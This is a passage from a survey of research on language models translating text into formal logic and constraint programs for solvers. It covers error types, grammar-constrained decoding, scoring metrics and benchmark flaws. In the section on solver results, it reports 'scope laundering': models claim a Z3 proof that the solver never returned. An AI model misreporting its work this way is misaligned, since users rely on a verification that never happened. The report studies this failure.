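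Selection probably also accounts for some of MiniZinc's reliability, since the instances it answers may be the easier ones. If OR-Tools answered all the instances that MiniZinc answered and matched its 92.4% accuracy on them, it would need to be right on only 81% of its remaining answers to reach its actual 89.3%. MiniZinc's lead over OR-Tools in accuracy when executed is therefore weak evidence that MiniZinc prevents mistakes. The larger lead that both have over plain Python has a clear cause in how CP-SAT works.

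### What fluency contributes

MiniZinc and OR-Tools both used CP-SAT as the solver, so a weaker solver can't explain the 18-point difference in GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to fluency, because language models have seen far more Python than MiniZinc. Most of the missing answers were timeouts rather than crashes, so a lack of fluency would mainly lead to constraint models that CP-SAT can't solve in time. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of MiniZinc's conversion step, which translates each constraint model into simpler constraints before CP-SAT starts and can produce a large problem that is slow to solve.

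Ishay and Lee provide more direct evidence, because they kept the language fixed and varied how much the models were told about it. On their hard grid puzzles, answer set programs reached 56.2% accuracy when the models had no reference material. A guide to Clingo of about 2,600 tokens raised this to 71.3%, close to the 72.2% that SMT reached without a guide. Syntax errors by the reasoning models fell from 84 to 16. A 22,000-token guide helped less, with 61.6% accuracy and 41 syntax errors, and the models left out more of the puzzles' constraints with it than with no guide. A short summary of the syntax therefore made up for most of the apparent weakness of answer set programs on these puzzles.

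Familiar code also seems to help with meaning, beyond avoiding syntax errors. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had open-weight models write the same true-or-false constraints in several formats. One was DIMACS, the plain text format that SAT solvers read. It replaces names with numbers, so if green is 1, clear is 2 and forward is 3, the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward" becomes:

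```
-1 -2 3 0
```

The minus signs mean "not", and the 0 ends the line. The line reads "not green, or not clear, or forward", which is the same rule. The other formats included three Python libraries in which the model could write the rule almost unchanged.

Bortolotti and colleagues scored each formula from 0 to 1 by comparing the assignments it allows with those the reference formula allows. On their own benchmark, DIMACS scored 0.36 and the three Python libraries scored 0.45 to 0.58, although DIMACS had the lowest rate of syntax errors, 20.5% against roughly 30% for the libraries. Valid DIMACS is easy to write because the format is so simple, but the model has to number the variables and rewrite the logic itself, and it presumably makes more mistakes there.

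### Asking the model to speed up the search

Wang and colleagues also ran every test with a second prompt, in which they asked for efficient solutions and suggested standard techniques such as tighter bounds and extra constraints. The problem's conditions stay the same, so a correct speed-up should never make an answer wrong.

The new prompt had little effect on the stronger models. GPT-5.3-Codex improved slightly with OR-Tools (70.2% to 71.1%) and MiniZinc (52.2% to 54.1%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with Python and got worse with MiniZinc. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 7.4 points with OR-Tools, and its accuracy when executed fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. The solutions' typical speed-up in Python and OR-Tools was about zero, and 40% to 63% of the instances solved with both prompts took longer with the new one.

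The small averages hide large changes in single problems, several of them in GPT-5.3-Codex's work:

- In a problem about covering bus shifts with as few drivers' duties as possible, the input included a lower limit on the number. The model took this limit for the true minimum, fixed the total at that value and removed the instruction to minimize. Accuracy on the problem fell from 75% to 8%, because most instances need more duties than the limit.
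- In a puzzle about connecting pairs of points, a 40-line MiniZinc model that solved every instance grew to 156 lines of supposedly helpful constraints. CP-SAT couldn't even load the result in time on four of the six instances, and accuracy fell to zero.
- In a chess problem that asks for a knight's route over the whole board, the model wrote a quick method for finding a route and passed the result to CP-SAT. Accuracy rose from 7% to 57%.

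The seating puzzle shows why such additions are risky. A model might add `ann < bob` to halve the search, assuming that swapping Ann and Bob makes no difference. This is sound if every clue treats the two alike, but if another clue puts Ann in seat 4, the constraints become unsatisfiable. Wang and colleagues found that a MiniZinc constraint of this type, valid only for interchangeable values, lowered accuracy on a third to almost half of the problems where models used it.

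Some speed-ups are safe by design. An OR-Tools hint, for example, suggests a starting point that CP-SAT can abandon, so a bad hint can slow the search but can't exclude the right answer. Wang and colleagues recommend having models state the variables, constraints and objective, and separately checking any speed-up the models add. Their results support this advice most strongly for weaker models.

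### Forcing the output to follow a grammar

Another remedy for unfamiliar languages is to prevent the model from producing invalid output. A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines every valid text in a language. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program checks the model's output against the grammar as it is generated and, before each new token, rules out every token that could not come next, so the model can pick only from the rest. For example, a name or a number may follow `abs(`, but a semicolon may not. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) applies this method to a logic for statements about time and uses the same restriction during training.

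In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) tested the method on 13 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models translated FOLIO problems for Prover9 and school word problems for SymPy. Small models improved most. When Gemma 2 2B was given no worked examples, none of the word-problem formulas it wrote without the grammar ran. With the grammar, all of them ran, but only 15% gave the right answer.

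With the grammar, the same model's execution rate on FOLIO rose from 7% to 60%, and its accuracy from 2% to 21%. It was therefore right on 35% of the problems that ran, about what guessing among three labels would give. The grammar replaced formulas that visibly failed with formulas that ran but gave almost no information about the correct label.

Grammar-constrained decoding also can't guarantee that a formula runs. The grammars in use are context-free, so their rules apply regardless of what the model wrote earlier. They can require a predicate to have arguments, but they can't detect that `Likes` has two arguments in one formula and one in the next, or that an equation uses a variable the model never defined.

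The restriction sometimes made larger models less accurate. With five worked examples, Qwen2.5 14B solved 56% of the word problems without the grammar and 36% with it, although nearly all its formulas ran either way. Raspanti and colleagues attribute the drop to a known bias, in which ruling out tokens one at a time can push a model towards a formula to which it assigns a low probability as a whole.

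### Building the formula as a tree

*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) has the language model break a sentence into parts and an ordinary program write the formula, so the model never has to write the solver's syntax. For "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine", the model first identifies the outermost element, "all", and rewrites the rest with a variable, as "x that regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine". It then splits this into a condition and a consequence, and continues until each piece is a simple statement about x. The pieces form a syntax tree.

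The program goes through the tree twice, first to collect and declare every name and predicate, with its number of arguments, and then to write the formulas in the syntax of Z3 or another solver. The first pass prevents the undeclared names that a context-free grammar would allow. If the model fills in every part of the tree, the solver can run the output.

When Putra and colleagues replaced Logic-LM's translation step with NL2Logic, 99% of the formulas ran for each of their 13 models, compared with 1% to 94% for the original step. But accuracy on the FOLIO problems that ran was only 26% to 41%, close to guessing. On ProofWriter, whose sentences are simpler, accuracy ranged from 37% to 91%.

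It's less clear how NL2Logic compares with grammar-constrained decoding. Putra and colleagues report that only 1% of Qwen2.5 7B's FOLIO output was valid with the grammar, but Raspanti and colleagues had measured an execution rate of 67% to 73% for the same model and dataset. Even in Putra and colleagues' own test, the larger Gemma 2 models were more accurate on FOLIO with the grammar. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 61% with the grammar and 40% with NL2Logic.

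Neither method checks the meaning of the formula. A grammar accepts both `abs(ann - bob) = 1` and its negation, `abs(ann - bob) != 1`. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023), a model constrained by a grammar translated "Adele spied Sherlock with a telescope" into a well-formed formula that didn't mention Sherlock. Nine of the ten errors sampled for sentences of this type were similar omissions.

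NL2Logic makes errors when it breaks sentences into parts. It sometimes translates "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" as "it is not the case that Alice is a student and likes coffee", which would also be true if Alice were a student who hated coffee. It also mishandles words with a hidden negation, and can get stuck in an endless loop turning "John is unable to walk" into "John is not unable to walk" and back. Because it treats each sentence separately, if John is Alice's father in a premise and her parent in the conclusion, the solver receives two unrelated predicates.

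## How translations misstate the problem

Nearly all the formulas NL2Logic produced for FOLIO ran, but most of the answers were wrong. A solver can expose some errors of meaning because they make the premises contradict each other, but most errors of meaning only change the solver's answer.

### Errors of form

Syntactic failures always show up in the solver's error messages. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) names missing brackets and type mismatches as the main causes.

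These failures persist in newer models. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, Anthropic's Claude did best of the models tested, but its Z3 code still had errors in about 25.5% of cases. Most were mismatches between sorts, which are Z3's types. For example, Z3 rejects a formula that compares a person with a date. Models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family made the same mistake and also used variables outside the formulas that defined them.

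### The badge problem, mistranslated

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts errors of meaning into mistranslations, omissions, fabrications and contradictions. The table uses the badge problem to show how a solver responds to each, and every row changes one part of the formalization. The conclusion to test is that Mia, a researcher without a badge, did not attend the talk, and the correct label is "true".

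| Error | What the model writes | Label | Warning from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `∀x (Researcher(x) ∧ Attended(x) → Badge(x))` | true | – |
| Missing bracket | `∀x (Researcher(x) ∧ Attended(x) → Badge(x)` | none | syntax error |
| "And" for "if … then" | `∀x (Researcher(x) ∧ Attended(x) ∧ Badge(x))` | none | contradiction, if the system makes both calls |
| Reversed implication | `∀x (Badge(x) → Researcher(x) ∧ Attended(x))` | uncertain | no |
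| Wrong quantifier | `∃x (Researcher(x) ∧ Attended(x) → Badge(x))` | uncertain | no |
| Wrong scope | `(∀x (Researcher(x) ∧ Attended(x))) → ∀x Badge(x)` | uncertain | no |
| Swapped arguments | `Attended(x, talk)` in the rule, `Attended(talk, mia)` in the conclusion | uncertain | no |
| Two names for one idea | `Badge(x)` in the rule, `¬HasBadge(mia)` in the fact | uncertain | no |
| Lost negation | `Badge(mia)` | uncertain | no |
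| Omitted premise | no `Researcher(mia)` | uncertain | no |
| Omitted condition | `∀x (Attended(x) → Badge(x))` | true | no |
| Invented premise | `¬Attended(mia)` added to the premises | true | no |

The rule with "and" means that everyone is a researcher who attended and has a badge. It implies that Mia has a badge, which another premise denies, so both calls to the prover find a contradiction. A system that made only the first call would report "true" for every conclusion, even "Mia speaks French".

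This error is visible only because the problem mentions someone without a badge. Without that premise, the faulty rule would be satisfiable and the prover would conclude without warning that Mia attended, although the correct label would be "uncertain".

The reversed rule means that everyone with a badge is a researcher who attended. It implies nothing about people without badges, so the prover can't determine whether Mia attended. If the text had given Mia a badge, the reversed rule would have proved that she attended, which doesn't follow from the original. The same mistake can therefore prevent a valid proof in one problem and produce an invalid one in another.

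If a rule uses `Badge` and a fact uses `HasBadge` for the same idea, the prover can't apply the rule to the fact, because it treats the two names as unrelated symbols. Either name works if the model uses it everywhere. Argument order must be consistent too, so `Attended(talk, mia)` is harmless if every formula puts the talk first.

The version with ∃ is almost trivial, since it is true if anyone isn't a researcher or didn't attend. Putting an "if … then" directly under "there exists" rarely captures what a sentence means. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) points out that FOLIO's own formula for "Some musicians love music" has this form. That formula would be true even if nobody loved music, as long as one person wasn't a musician.

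A model can also choose a predicate whose meaning differs from the English. In one problem Kim and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores. The resulting answer was "true", but the correct answer was "false". A prover can't detect this kind of error because it has no access to the English phrase.

### Premises that are too weak or too strong

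Most of the table can be explained by whether an error weakens or strengthens the premises. Weakened premises follow from the originals, so anything the prover derives from them does too. Its "true" and "false" labels are therefore reliable, and only "uncertain" may be wrong. The omitted premise, the second name for the badge and the change from ∀ to ∃ all weaken the premises, as did the loss of information in LINC's translations.

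If the formalized premises are stronger than the originals, the label "uncertain" is reliable, but the other two may be wrong. For example, leaving out the condition that the person is a researcher strengthens the rule, because it then says that everyone who attended had a badge. The label is still right for Mia. But the rule would also prove that a visitor who isn't a researcher and has no badge stayed away, which the original premises leave open. A reversed implication is neither weaker nor stronger than the original, so any of the three labels may be wrong.

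In first-order logic, omitting a premise can remove conclusions but can't add them, whereas a missing rule can do either in a logic program that treats whatever can't be proved as false.

### Errors on steamroller problems

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, counted translation errors by type. They generated what they call steamroller problems, using the hardest setting of PrOntoQA's generator of category worlds. The December 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro translated 100 problems at each of three lengths into logic programs for the Fusemate solver.

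The sentences follow templates, so McGinness and Baumgartner could write a grammar that turns each one into its correct formula. A theorem prover then tested whether the correct formulas entailed each line of the model's program.

One paper divided semantic errors by what it takes to fix them. A program can fix a shallow error without the original text, such as `cats(x)` in one rule and `cat(x)` in another. Fixing a deep error requires the text. In one example, "Each integer is not fruity" became a rule that everything fruity is an integer. From that rule, a first-order prover can't show that Wren, an integer, is not fruity.

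The table gives the average number of errors per 100 problems, without a worked example in the prompt and then with one.

| Type of error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong symbols, such as `-?` for `?-` | 1.3 → 3.3 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 2.7 |
| Ordinary language in the program | 3.7 → 1.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| Formatting marks around the program | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.7 → 0.0 | 5.7 → 0.7 |
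| Outside knowledge in place of the text | 2.0 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 4.3 → 5.3 |
| Other syntax errors | 0.3 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
| Shallow semantic errors | 12.0 → 10.0 | 4.7 → 3.7 | 18.7 → 16.7 |
| Deep semantic errors | 32.3 → 19.3 | 1.0 → 1.7 | 36.7 → 27.7 |
| Problems with any error | 34.3 → 24.3 | 6.0 → 6.0 | 43.3 → 32.7 |

Using outside knowledge counts as a syntax error here because it tends to produce code that the solver can't parse. For example, one model replaced the category "even" with a test for division by two.

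More than 80% of the faulty translations contained a semantic error. The worked example removed most of the formatting marks and stray language, but it cut semantic errors by only about 30% for GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro and did not reduce them for GPT-4.

Translation errors also explain nearly all the wrong answers. With one worked example, the pipeline solved 76% of problems correctly for GPT-3.5, 94% for GPT-4 and 67% for Gemini-Pro. After automatic correction of every line the prover could fix, accuracy rose to 98%, 99.5% and 96%. An ordinary system can't make all these corrections, because the method for fixing deep errors needs the correct formulas.

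McGinness and Baumgartner also reran 440 problems with wrong answers, once as logic programs, which treat anything unprovable as false, and once in first-order logic. A correct translation of a PrOntoQA problem gives the same answer either way. With only the syntax errors fixed, 57% of the statements that the first-order prover accepted were true, compared with 16% for the logic program. If a translation omits the rules that make Tom a cat, the logic program treats "Tom is a cat" as false, while first-order logic leaves it undecided.

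### Model-written and student-written formulas

Logic students make translation mistakes too. *Evaluating LLMs Capabilities at Natural Language to Logic Translation* (Brunello, Ferrarese and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with more than 14 million first attempts by students. The attempts came from exercises in the textbook *Language, Proof and Logic*, which describe cubes, tetrahedra and dodecahedra on a board. The comparison used 208 different sentences, and the models received a list of the allowed predicates.

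The average student was right on 86.0% of first attempts, Llama on 87.5% and Gemma on 88.0%. The models led by about three or four sentences. Students' accuracy fell steadily with difficulty, from 94.9% on the easiest group of sentences to 47.4% on the hardest, but the models' accuracy didn't follow this order. Both models solved the two hardest sentences, and Gemma solved only 53.8% of a group that students found fairly easy.

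The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of wrong formulas.

| Type of error | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives and quantifiers | 11 | 13 |
| Unknown relation or wrong number of arguments | 0 | 2 |
| Brackets | 2 | 2 |
| Other syntax errors | 13 | 5 |
| Valid formula with the wrong meaning | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 25 |

Almost all of these errors are syntactic, the opposite of the steamroller result. The two studies set different tasks, and each textbook exercise is a single sentence with a fixed vocabulary, so a model can't give one idea two names. The test also stopped checking each formula at its first syntax error, so some formulas that didn't parse may also have had the wrong meaning.

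The wording that caused trouble differed too. On sentences with "at least", students were right 75.0% of the time, Llama 30.0% and Gemma 20.0%. "There are at least two cubes" needs two variables and a condition that they differ:

```
∃x ∃y (Cube(x) ∧ Cube(y) ∧ ¬(x = y))
```

The prompt forbade the symbol ≠, so some of the failures may have come from models using it anyway and failing the syntax check. On sentences with "some", both models were always right, and students were right 89.3% of the time.

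### Errors in long problem descriptions

The description of a combinatorial problem can be several paragraphs long, with some rules in the main text and others in the notes on input and output. Wang and colleagues examined how such descriptions were translated in the CP-SynC-XL programs that stated constraints through OR-Tools.

In 837 instances across the three language models, the program returned an answer that broke the problem's constraints. The verifier found these cases by adding the answer to a reference model, which made the reference model unsatisfiable. These cases made up 84% to 100% of each language model's wrong answers. Wang and colleagues read the code for the twelve problems with the most cases, 750 instances in total, and sorted the translation errors by cause.

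| Cause | Instances | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints dropped from a long text | 282 | 38 |
| Misread output format | 270 | 36 |
| A familiar problem imposed on a different one | 120 | 16 |
| Misread marker values in the input | 78 | 10 |

The shares are approximate. Wang and colleagues assigned one main cause to each problem, except one problem, which they split between two causes, and their counts for the individual problems add up to 736.

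Wrong answers to the Travelling Purchaser problem were split between two kinds of error. In this problem, a buyer visits markets in different cities to collect goods as cheaply as possible and may skip cities. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a round trip through every city, which is the rule of the better known travelling salesman problem and excludes cheaper routes. The audit attributes the other half of the wrong answers to dropped constraints, because the programs didn't tie purchases tightly enough to the route and could allow purchases in a city that the route never reached.

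In Kidney Exchange, all three models misread the output format. The program must name a successor for every patient–donor pair, and the models wrote an unmatched pair as its own successor, which the verifier doesn't accept. In a problem about Mario, who has limited fuel, a 0 in the fuel table marks a move that uses no fuel. GPT-5.3-Codex read it as a missing connection and removed every such move.

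The problem descriptions rarely spell out such conventions, so a person reading them would also have had to guess. Format and marker errors make up 46% of the audited answers, and they are weaker evidence of how well the models read the problems than the dropped constraints are. The Kidney Exchange counts are consistent with this, since each of the three models gave 35 to 37 wrong answers.

Dropped constraints do more damage in constraint solving than omitted premises do in deduction. A first-order prover with too few premises returns "uncertain", whereas a constraint solver with too few constraints may return an assignment that breaks a missing rule. If the description has nine constraints and the program includes seven, CP-SAT finds an optimal solution to the seven and reports success, with no signal that a repair step could use. Constraints that are too tight are less harmful because any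 answer still meets the original constraints, although it may not be the best one, and sometimes there is no answer.

### Why scores for translations mislead

Researchers score translations automatically because checking formulas by hand is slow and takes training in logic. Exact match compares the text of a formula with a reference, so it rejects `∀x (¬Badge(x) → ¬(Researcher(x) ∧ Attended(x)))` even though this formula means the same as the correct badge rule. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is more lenient because it counts shared sequences of symbols, but these are weak evidence that two formulas mean the same thing. A formula with ∃ in place of ∀ scores well because it differs from the reference by only one symbol.

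To test logical equivalence, a solver checks whether two formulas can differ in truth value. The test accepts any rewording, but only if both formulas use the same predicates. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* illustrates this difficulty with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". One formula uses a predicate for a student passing an exam, another uses a single predicate for "passed some exam", and a third represents passing as receiving a sufficient grade. All three are defensible, but no two are equivalent. The best choice depends on the other sentences, since the single predicate can't express which exam a student passed.

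LE, a graded score introduced with MALLS, a set of 28,000 sentences with formulas by GPT-4, was meant to avoid this problem. It pairs up the predicates of two formulas and measures the share of true/false combinations on which the formulas agree. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues test it on "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference has separate predicates for being a country and being in the EU, and a model might reasonably merge them into one. The merged version agrees with the reference in 7 of 8 combinations and scores 0.875. If the model keeps the predicates separate but writes "some" for "every", it scores a perfect 1, because LE ignores quantifiers.

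Equivalence has a further weakness, which is that a reference records only one reading of a sentence. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use the example "Every student read a book". The students may each have read a different book, or there may be one book that all of them read:

```
∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))
∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))
```

Both formulas are correct translations, and a model that picks the one missing from the benchmark gets no credit.

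Many papers check a translation by running the solver and comparing its answer with the published one. This needs no reference formulas, so the model can use any vocabulary. But two of the faulty translations in the badge table still lead to "true". When the published answer is "uncertain", a translation that is too weak usually passes, and even an empty list of premises would. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues add that the score is the same whether a model mistranslates one sentence of a story or all of them.

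### Translation accuracy of newer models

Brunello, Geatti and colleagues gave the models the vocabulary along with each sentence, then tested for equivalence. The table compares three scores, each from 0 to 1, on 1,565 premises from FOLIO.

| Model | Equivalent to the reference | LE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
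| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The four models have nearly the same LE scores, and Qwen3-8B ties with o3-mini. On the equivalence test, o3-mini scores six to eight points higher than the others. On 159 textbook sentences of the kind the students translated, o3-mini scored 0.94 and the other models 0.84 or 0.85.

A pipeline that has to choose its own predicates has a harder task than this, and it usually has to translate several sentences correctly. A FOLIO story has about six premises. At 80% accuracy per sentence, the chance of translating all six correctly is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, if the errors are independent.

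Some of the errors on FOLIO are in the benchmark's reference formulas. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues checked 302 sentences on which o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini were marked wrong in every run, and found that the reference was wrong in 93. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues later reviewed all 275 items in FOLIO's validation set, counting the premises of each story as one item. They found wrong formulas in 117 items (42.5%), of which 29 had invalid formulas and 88 had valid formulas with the wrong meaning. Ambiguity affected 49 items. Among 100 items from MALLS, 42 had wrong formulas and 51 had ambiguous sentences.

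They then scored three models against the original and the corrected formulas. The table gives the percentage of translations equivalent to the reference.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 |

On the original FOLIO, the three models were within four points of each other. With the corrected formulas, Gemma 4, a 2026 model, led by almost 13 points, so the faulty references had hidden most of its advantage. On the unambiguous sentences, it reached 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS. Some of the gain may come from the corrected vocabulary that the models also received as input. The corrected formulas are also open to dispute. The two reviewers at first disagreed on whether the original formula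 was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO's items, and settled these cases by discussion.

Long sentences remain difficult, at least for small models. Clark and Katz had three models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters translate sentences with 7 to 10 predicates each. Of the 3,000 formulas, 692 matched the reference, 1,020 were well formed but did not match it, and 1,288 were malformed. The same models got 66% to 74% of formulas right on three benchmarks with short, templated sentences, including ProofWriter and PrOntoQA.

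## Premises the text leaves unsaid

A formalization can translate every sentence of a text correctly and still leave the solver without an answer, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Readers supply these missing premises without noticing, and language models that reason in text also supply them, but a solver uses only the formulas it receives.

### Two dogs in a field

Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, give an everyday example: two dogs are fighting in a field, so they are outside. If one of the dogs is Rex, the premise is `InField(rex)` and the conclusion is `Outside(rex)`. A prover returns "uncertain", because it treats the two predicates as unrelated names. The reader's missing fact is:

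```
∀x (InField(x) → Outside(x))
```

With this rule, the label becomes "true". The rule is plausible but not always correct, since some sports fields are indoors.

Logicians call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of advice to take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. The advice follows once we add the rule "if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella". But a rule of the form "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion" would complete any argument, however bad. A solver can check whether an added premise is enough to prove the conclusion, but not whether we should accept that premise.

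The missing fact is often trivial, such as that Harry is a person or that a father is a parent. *LOGICPO* (2025) sorted failed translations of FOLIO problems by hand. Missing implicit information accounted for 22 of 72 errors by LINC and 18 of 126 by Logic-LM, both with GPT-3.5. It also accounted for 10 of the 48 errors by a small Llama model that the paper trained on translations that had led a prover to the right label. FOLIO's writers paired every sentence with a formula, so their stories probably leave out less than ordinary documents do.

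### Contracts under strict entailment

ContractNLI, a benchmark built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements, pairs contract passages with hypotheses that each passage may entail, contradict or leave open ("neutral"). The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Annotators for *Know Your Limits*, the June 2026 study of legal reasoning, relabeled part of the benchmark using the solver's strict test for entailment.

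| Original label | New label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| entailed | neutral | 71 |
| contradicted | neutral | 18 |
| neutral | entailed | 14 |
| neutral | contradicted | 4 |
| entailed | contradicted | 1 |
| contradicted | entailed | 1 |

The paper's text lists 400 relabeled examples, but the totals in its table add up to 500. If the table is right, 210 examples were originally entailed, and a third of them became neutral.

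In one of these examples, the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the passage doesn't establish.

The researchers then reworded some of the neutral hypotheses so that they no longer needed an unstated premise, which brought the total to 610 examples. One passage covers all information, whatever the form in which a party discloses or records it. The hypothesis that this may include spoken information is neutral under their rules because it assumes that speech is such a form. Replacing "spoken" with "recorded" makes it entailed. Labeling the original hypothesis neutral is a very strict reading, since speaking is an obvious way to disclose something.

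### Five models in four set-ups

The study compared four ways of labeling the examples:

- **Guidelines:** the model read the annotators' guidelines and labeled the text directly.
- **Formula prompt:** the model received the prompt for writing formulas but returned only a label.
- **Own formulas:** the model wrote formulas and then chose a label by reasoning over them.
- **Z3:** the solver ran on the model's formulas.

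The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of examples where the Z3 code still failed after three rounds of repair or the formalized premises contradicted each other. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

| Model | Guidelines | Formula prompt | Own formulas | Z3 | No usable Z3 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
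| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Every model scored higher when it reasoned over its own formulas than Z3 did on the same formulas. Part of the gap comes from code that never ran. On the examples with a usable result, Z3 was right on about 59% for DeepSeek and 64% for GPT-OSS, close to the 64% and 65% that these models scored on all examples. Only Claude clearly benefited from writing formulas before answering. Qwen and Llama gained three or four points over the guidelines, and the other two models lost a little.

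The solver also changed the kind of mistake. The next table shows the two most common errors as a percentage of all examples.

| Model | Neutral labeled entailed: guidelines → Z3 | Entailed labeled neutral: guidelines → Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 → 3.9 | 2.5 → 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 → 1.1 | 9.8 → 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 → 8.2 | 6.5 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.9 → 12.6 | 1.3 → 14.9 |
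| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 → 11.3 | 4.2 → 27.3 |

Models that labeled the text directly often treated a hypothesis as proved when the passage left it open. Every model made this error less often with Z3, but Z3 missed more of the hypotheses that the passage does entail.

Claude's Z3 results are inconsistent. The study's breakdown puts wrong labels at 12.0% of examples, but the reported accuracy of 74.5% implies 25.5%, and there were no unusable results to account for the difference. If the breakdown is right, Z3 scored 88%, higher than Claude's own reasoning. The main text also describes the 25.5% as the rate of errors in Claude's code, but the appendix defines it as the rate of wrong labels. The 8.5-point gap between Claude and Z3 is therefore weak evidence that the solver did worse.

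### Solver results that no solver returned

In all five models, the researchers found a failure they call "scope laundering," in which a model outputs "entailed" or "contradicted" as if it had run the solver, but Z3 returns "neutral" when someone runs the code. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without its invalid inputs). In the dog example, a model would write `InField(rex)` and `Outside(rex)`, omit the rule that connects them, and present the conclusion as proved by Z3.

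Such a label may still be correct. The model can presumably use the contract's wording where its formulas have lost some of the meaning, which would explain how it can outscore a solver given the same formulas. But a user who trusts the label because a solver supposedly checked it is relying on the model's judgment.

The opposite failure was much rarer. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 4.4% for Claude, Z3 correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model had missed in its own formulas, for example by overlooking a "for all" inside a "there exists". The researchers call this "implicit constraint blindness".

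Other failures came from the formulas. Llama often mixed Python with SMT-LIB, the standard text format for SMT solvers, so its code didn't run. Models also invented premises. The prompt told them to write down assumptions from the contract's context as formulas. For a clause about returning materials on request, one model added permissions and a rule that obligations outlast the agreement, neither of which was in the passage. Z3 therefore never worked from the text alone, and it returned many "neutral" answers even though the prompt had asked for these assumptions.

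### Whether one right formalization exists

Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 49% of the labels by chance. Most of the disagreements were between "entailed" and "neutral".

When one annotator chooses "entailed" and another chooses "neutral", the first may be accepting a background premise that the second does not. The first asks what follows from the passage and that premise together, while the second asks what follows from the passage alone. Each could write a formalization that is faithful to the passage as they read it. On this view, whether a formalization is right depends on which background premises are chosen.

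The 19% disagreement rate doesn't measure this directly. The researchers report that long, complex sentences were hard to label even for annotators with training in formal reasoning, so some disagreements were probably misreadings. Two people who agree on a label might also write formulas that aren't equivalent. The 81.0% agreement rate isn't a ceiling for the models either. If the logician always sided with one of the two annotators, the annotators would have matched the final labels about 90% of the time on average.

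The guidelines give better evidence, because they show how hard it is to exclude background premises. Under them, "the company must disclose information to affiliates" entails that it may do so. A prover needs a further rule that whatever is required is also permitted. The guidelines treat this rule as part of the meaning of "must". But they label "the company may disclose confidential information" as neutral when the premise allows disclosure to affiliates, because the hypothesis drops the restriction. The hypothesis does follow if it means that the company may disclose the information to someone.

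In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) look for sufficient and necessary formulas rather than a single exact translation. A sufficient formula entails the original statement, so a system can safely enforce it. A necessary formula follows from the statement, so a system can safely rely on it. If a clause forbids sharing information with third parties, "share it with nobody" is sufficient, because anyone who obeys it also obeys the clause. "Don't share it with competitors" is necessary if competitors are third parties. A solver compares the candidate formulas with each other, but a language model judges how they relate to the text, so the guarantee holds only if the model never accepts a false entailment.

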